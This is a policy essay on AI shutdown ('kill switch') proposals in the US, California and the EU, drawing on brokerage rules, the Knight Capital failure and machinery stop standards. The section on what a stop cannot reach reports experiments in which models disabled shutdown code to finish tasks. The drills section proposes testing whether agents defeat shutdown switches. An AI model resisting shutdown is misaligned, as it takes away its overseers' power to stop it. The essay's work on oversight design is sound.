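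The resulting recommendations appeared in mid-November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they call for verified protocols for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) reports that developers would have to show they can stop their models, and that the state could step in when a company refused to act. None of this is law, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

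US Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown switch but leave it mainly with developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt on 16 September to fast-track a bill of that name.

The EU's AI Act gives one stopping power to the people overseeing high-risk systems and another to the European Commission. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. That person usually works for the business using the system, such as an employer screening job applicants, and not for its developer or the state. Article 14 does not cover general-purpose models as such. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain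 AI incidents* notes that Article 55, which covers the riskiest of these models, does not require a stop button. But Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, requires the company's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reports. Any shutdown mechanism is more dependable when the model accepts being stopped. But the code gives nobody outside Microsoft the power to order a stop, and Microsoft can rewrite it.

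| Rule or proposal | Status | Who may order a stop | Who carries it out | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, in committee | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | Developer | Homeland Security, after the order |
| California's recommendations | Advice to legislators | State officials, in an emergency | Developer | The developer demonstrates its ability in advance, and the protocol needs verification |
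| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer, under its own protocol | Developer; cluster operators for customers' models | A yearly auditor would have checked compliance |
| Export-control directive, June 2026 | Carried out, then lifted | Commerce Department | Developer | Commerce's general enforcement powers |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies from December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses | The person overseeing the system | The same person, using controls the provider designed | No separate check |
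| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law, in force | European Commission | Provider | The Commission, through its power to demand information |

Except for SB 1047's clause on computing clusters, every law and proposal for the most capable models leaves the means of shutting a model down with the company that built it. Financial regulators faced the same choice in 2010 and decided differently.

### Brokers and their trading clients

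Only members of a stock exchange can send orders to it directly. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting fast-trading clients use their membership, and some of those clients' orders reached the market without the broker checking them. A faulty program at one client could run up debts that the broker had to pay, or disturb prices for everyone.

The SEC ended this with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. A broker that provides market access must check orders before they reach the market. Its system must block orders that would take a client past a pre-set credit limit, that appear to be duplicates, or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks.

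Under the rule, a trading firm's controls cannot replace its broker's, because the firm could switch off or alter its own controls without the broker knowing. This applies even if the firm has better software and knows its own strategies far better than the broker does. The broker may buy its software from someone else if the supplier is independent of the firm and only the broker controls the settings.

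The rule's one exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a registered broker and is closer to the final customer, if the first broker reviews the arrangement thoroughly and puts it in a written contract. The first broker remains responsible if the checks fail, and it must keep the credit and order-size limits itself. The SEC thus let a broker with better information about the customer take over some checks, but not the ones that prevent a sudden disaster.

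In AI, the closest equivalent to the broker is the company whose data centre runs the model. That company can cut off the model's power or network connection without understanding how the model works. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls stopping AI in one building potentially "trivially easy" in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters would have worked this way.

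Unlike a broker, which loses its own money when a client's orders go wrong, a data-centre company would lose little from a client's mistakes unless the law made it liable. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent from companies that have invested in them, as Anthropic does from Amazon. An investor may hesitate to stop a product it has paid for. Even so, a data-centre operator with a legal duty to obey a public authority's order would provide a second way to stop a model, which would still work if the developer's own systems failed.

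### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its own software quickly. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened.

Knight had written new code for the system that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked. The new code reused a signal that had once activated an older program. Knight had not used that program since 2003, but it was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, the old program began sending orders and did not detect that other traders had already filled them.

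Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Once trading began, staff could see a problem but didn't know its cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old program too.

Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Stopping the program did not undo those trades. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to close out the rest of its positions at a loss. Within days it needed a rescue by investors, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

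The harm from a runaway system depends on how fast it acts and how long each step of the response takes:

harm ≈ rate × (time to notice + time to order a stop + time to carry it out)

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. At that rate, a stop five minutes after the opening would have left it with about $740 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. Most of the actual delay came in the first two terms, because the staff did not know which program to stop and had no procedure for shutting down the whole system while they identified it.

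Because Knight was a broker, Rule 15c3-5 had put it in charge of the controls on its own orders. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule, partly because it had no control that would halt the system when orders went far beyond the firm's limits. Giving the right party the power to shut a system down evidently does not ensure that the party builds a good way to do it.

By the same formula, an outside official cannot be the only person able to order a stop. H.R. 9917 would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before acting. California's advisers want reports within 48 hours. Both processes are far too slow for software that works at Knight's speed. The developer's own staff must be able to stop a model immediately, without waiting for permission. The outside official's power is for cases where the staff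 can't or won't stop it.

### Why an emergency stop replaces nothing else

Most industrial machines have a red emergency stop button. Under the EU's machinery rules, such devices are "a back-up to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and the international standard ISO 13850 treats them the same way. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the presence of a stop button to justify leaving the guard off a saw.

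An emergency stop button helps only after something has gone wrong. Somebody has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and by then the machine may already have done damage. So designers first try to remove the hazard, then put guards around what remains, and add the button for cases they did not foresee.

A machine with excellent guards still needs an emergency stop, unless stopping it would not reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a developer with good monitoring would still need a shutdown mechanism, and having one would not exempt it from an audit. These safeguards act at different times, so none can replace another.

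Two other machinery rules would also suit AI. Stopping a machine must not create new hazards, so some machines cut the power immediately while others slow to a halt first. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. An AI law could likewise let either the developer or the state stop a model but require both to agree before it runs again. A developer under commercial pressure could then not overrule a stop on its own.

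### Wrongful and political orders

Whoever can shut down a dangerous model can also use that power to punish its developer. In June the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Commerce directive. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone finds a vulnerability. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer, also at R Street, thinks a formal power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an attack.

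Supporters of H.R. 9917 can reply that the government has shown it can stop a model without the bill, and with fewer safeguards. The bill would require a finding that a listed incident had happened, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court. Anthropic, which objected to the June order, agrees that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export controls the fastest and least accountable option the administration had.

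This reply is only partly convincing. The Secretary who gave the order would also decide the first appeal, and could deny it by not responding. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. The phrase about unintended goals is vague enough that a determined official might apply it to a model that a user had tricked. The bill would also leave the Commerce Department's existing powers in place, so an administration that disliked the new procedure could use those instead.

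California's proposal addresses some of this by limiting when and how officials could order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that was sufficient and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. A quick hearing before a judge protects a developer much better than a petition to the official who ordered the shutdown.

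Leaving the decision to the developer has its own bias. Suppose that a stop costs D, that harm of size H will follow with probability p if nobody acts, and that the stop would prevent a share s of that harm. The stop is worth ordering when

p × s × H > D

With illustrative figures of $200 million for D, $20 billion for H and one half for s, the stop is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If the developer bore the whole cost of the stop but only a tenth of the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers, the stop would be worthwhile for the company only if that chance exceeded 20%. An honest company that counted only its own losses would therefore wait too long. An official is tempted to act too soon if a stop costs the government nothing, so the order needs a test that a court can review.

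### Services that depend on the model

Hospitals, banks and software companies rely on particular models, so suddenly shutting one down could harm people whom the model itself would not have harmed. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt such work overnight. The think tank CEPA argues that the June order, which was meant to hinder attackers, hurt the people who defend computer systems.

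The bill addresses this mainly through graduated steps. In the arithmetic above, slowing a model might cost $20 million, a tenth as much as stopping it, and still prevent 30% of the harm. Slowing it would then be worthwhile above a probability of about 0.3%, so officials could justify a mild step on much weaker evidence than a full stop would need. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move a service to a backup.

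These are things for the department to consider, and the final rules might omit them. The June order shows why they matter. It was aimed at foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest. Better controls for suspending particular users would make a blunt order less likely.

Mark Beall heads the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill. He compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster because they can stop. Customers might trust a model more if they knew that its maker had practised switching them to a substitute, but they would have little reason to if the maker had only promised to do it.

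### What a stop cannot reach

Stopping a model on its developer's servers does not stop everything the model has started. In Gulf News' example, an AI agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and halting the agent does not cancel the payment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and disconnect agents from the machines that run their models, rather than only end the agents' processes.

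An agent may also keep running after the model behind it is shut down. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star that the small program connecting a model to its tools can switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. If American models were unavailable, it could use a Chinese one.

The model might also interfere with a shutdown. Világgazdaság describes experiments in which some models altered or disabled the code that was about to shut them down, so that they could finish a task. The best defence is to run the shutdown mechanism where the model cannot edit it. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells such a mechanism to businesses that use agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that it blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says the shutdown holds even if the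 agent tries to evade it.

Copies that the developer does not control are the hardest case. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and no order to the company will stop them. The British government rejected a proposed kill-switch amendment partly on the grounds that blocking models at home would not prevent people from building or misusing them elsewhere. H.R. 9917 applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar interface. It requires the department to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions, but it provides no way to recall weights already released.

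This objection does not defeat the bill, because the most capable American models mostly run on servers that their developers control or rent. But officials would have to judge the danger of an open-weight model before its release. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would work only with valid authorisation, which could make it possible to stop copies that no company controls. Whoever issued the authorisations could also stop much more than one dangerous model, so wrongful use would be a much more serious concern.

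*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should hold their own switches because an official might need to stop several companies at once. The state could then shut systems down itself as well as order companies to do so. Hackers could also target a government switch and use it to cut off the services that depend on every model it controlled. Giving the switches to each data-centre operator instead would spread that risk, but officials would have more calls to make in an emergency.

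Thierer also warns that companies would do no more than the government's standard requires, which would create a "false baseline of safety". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security accepts that a switch would not address every risk but thinks it would set a minimum that developers have to meet. Machinery regulators dealt with the same worry by forbidding manufacturers to treat an emergency stop button as a substitute for other safeguards, and Congress could put the same rule in the bill.

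### Drills

Much of this disagreement is about facts that a few well-designed drills could establish.

In the simplest test, an official orders a developer, without warning, to stop one model in one region while customers there move to a backup. Observers time each step, from the official's decision to outside confirmation that the model has stopped. If companies stop their models in minutes and officials take hours to decide, the case for giving developers the main responsibility is strong. If a company's staff keep asking their managers for permission, the outside order matters more.

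A second drill would test whether the developer's most capable agents can defeat its shutdown switch. In a closed environment, testers would give the agents a task that the shutdown would interrupt and see whether they delay or disable it. The testers would then repeat the trial with a cut-off held by the data-centre operator. If the agents sometimes defeated the developer's switch but never the data-centre operator's cut-off, it would be hard to argue that the developer's switch was enough. At Salem, the operators' switch stopped the reactor because it worked through a device that the failed automatic signal did not reach.

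The process for confirming a shutdown needs its own test. Before a drill, an outside team could start several copies of the model that are missing from the developer's list, and the inspectors would have to find them. If the inspectors relied on the company's telemetry and found none of the copies, the verification clause in H.R. 9917 would be of little use unless officials also inspected the machines.

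Officials need practice too. They could work through 40 invented case files, only half of which legally justify a stop, and one of the 40 could resemble the June dispute. Counting the needless orders and missed emergencies would help measure the risk of wrongful use. The exercise would not show how officials treat a company the president dislikes, so the right to a prompt court hearing would still matter.

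A few drills could expose a bad design but not prove that a stop is highly reliable. Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in 20 would take about 60 drills without a failure, or 15 years at four drills a year. Engineers can test the stop on individual servers every day and collect 300 results in under a year, enough to rule out a rate above one in 100 for that part of the system. Those tests would miss a fault in whatever controls all the servers together, such as a single administrator's account, so the company would still have to test stopping the whole system occasionally.
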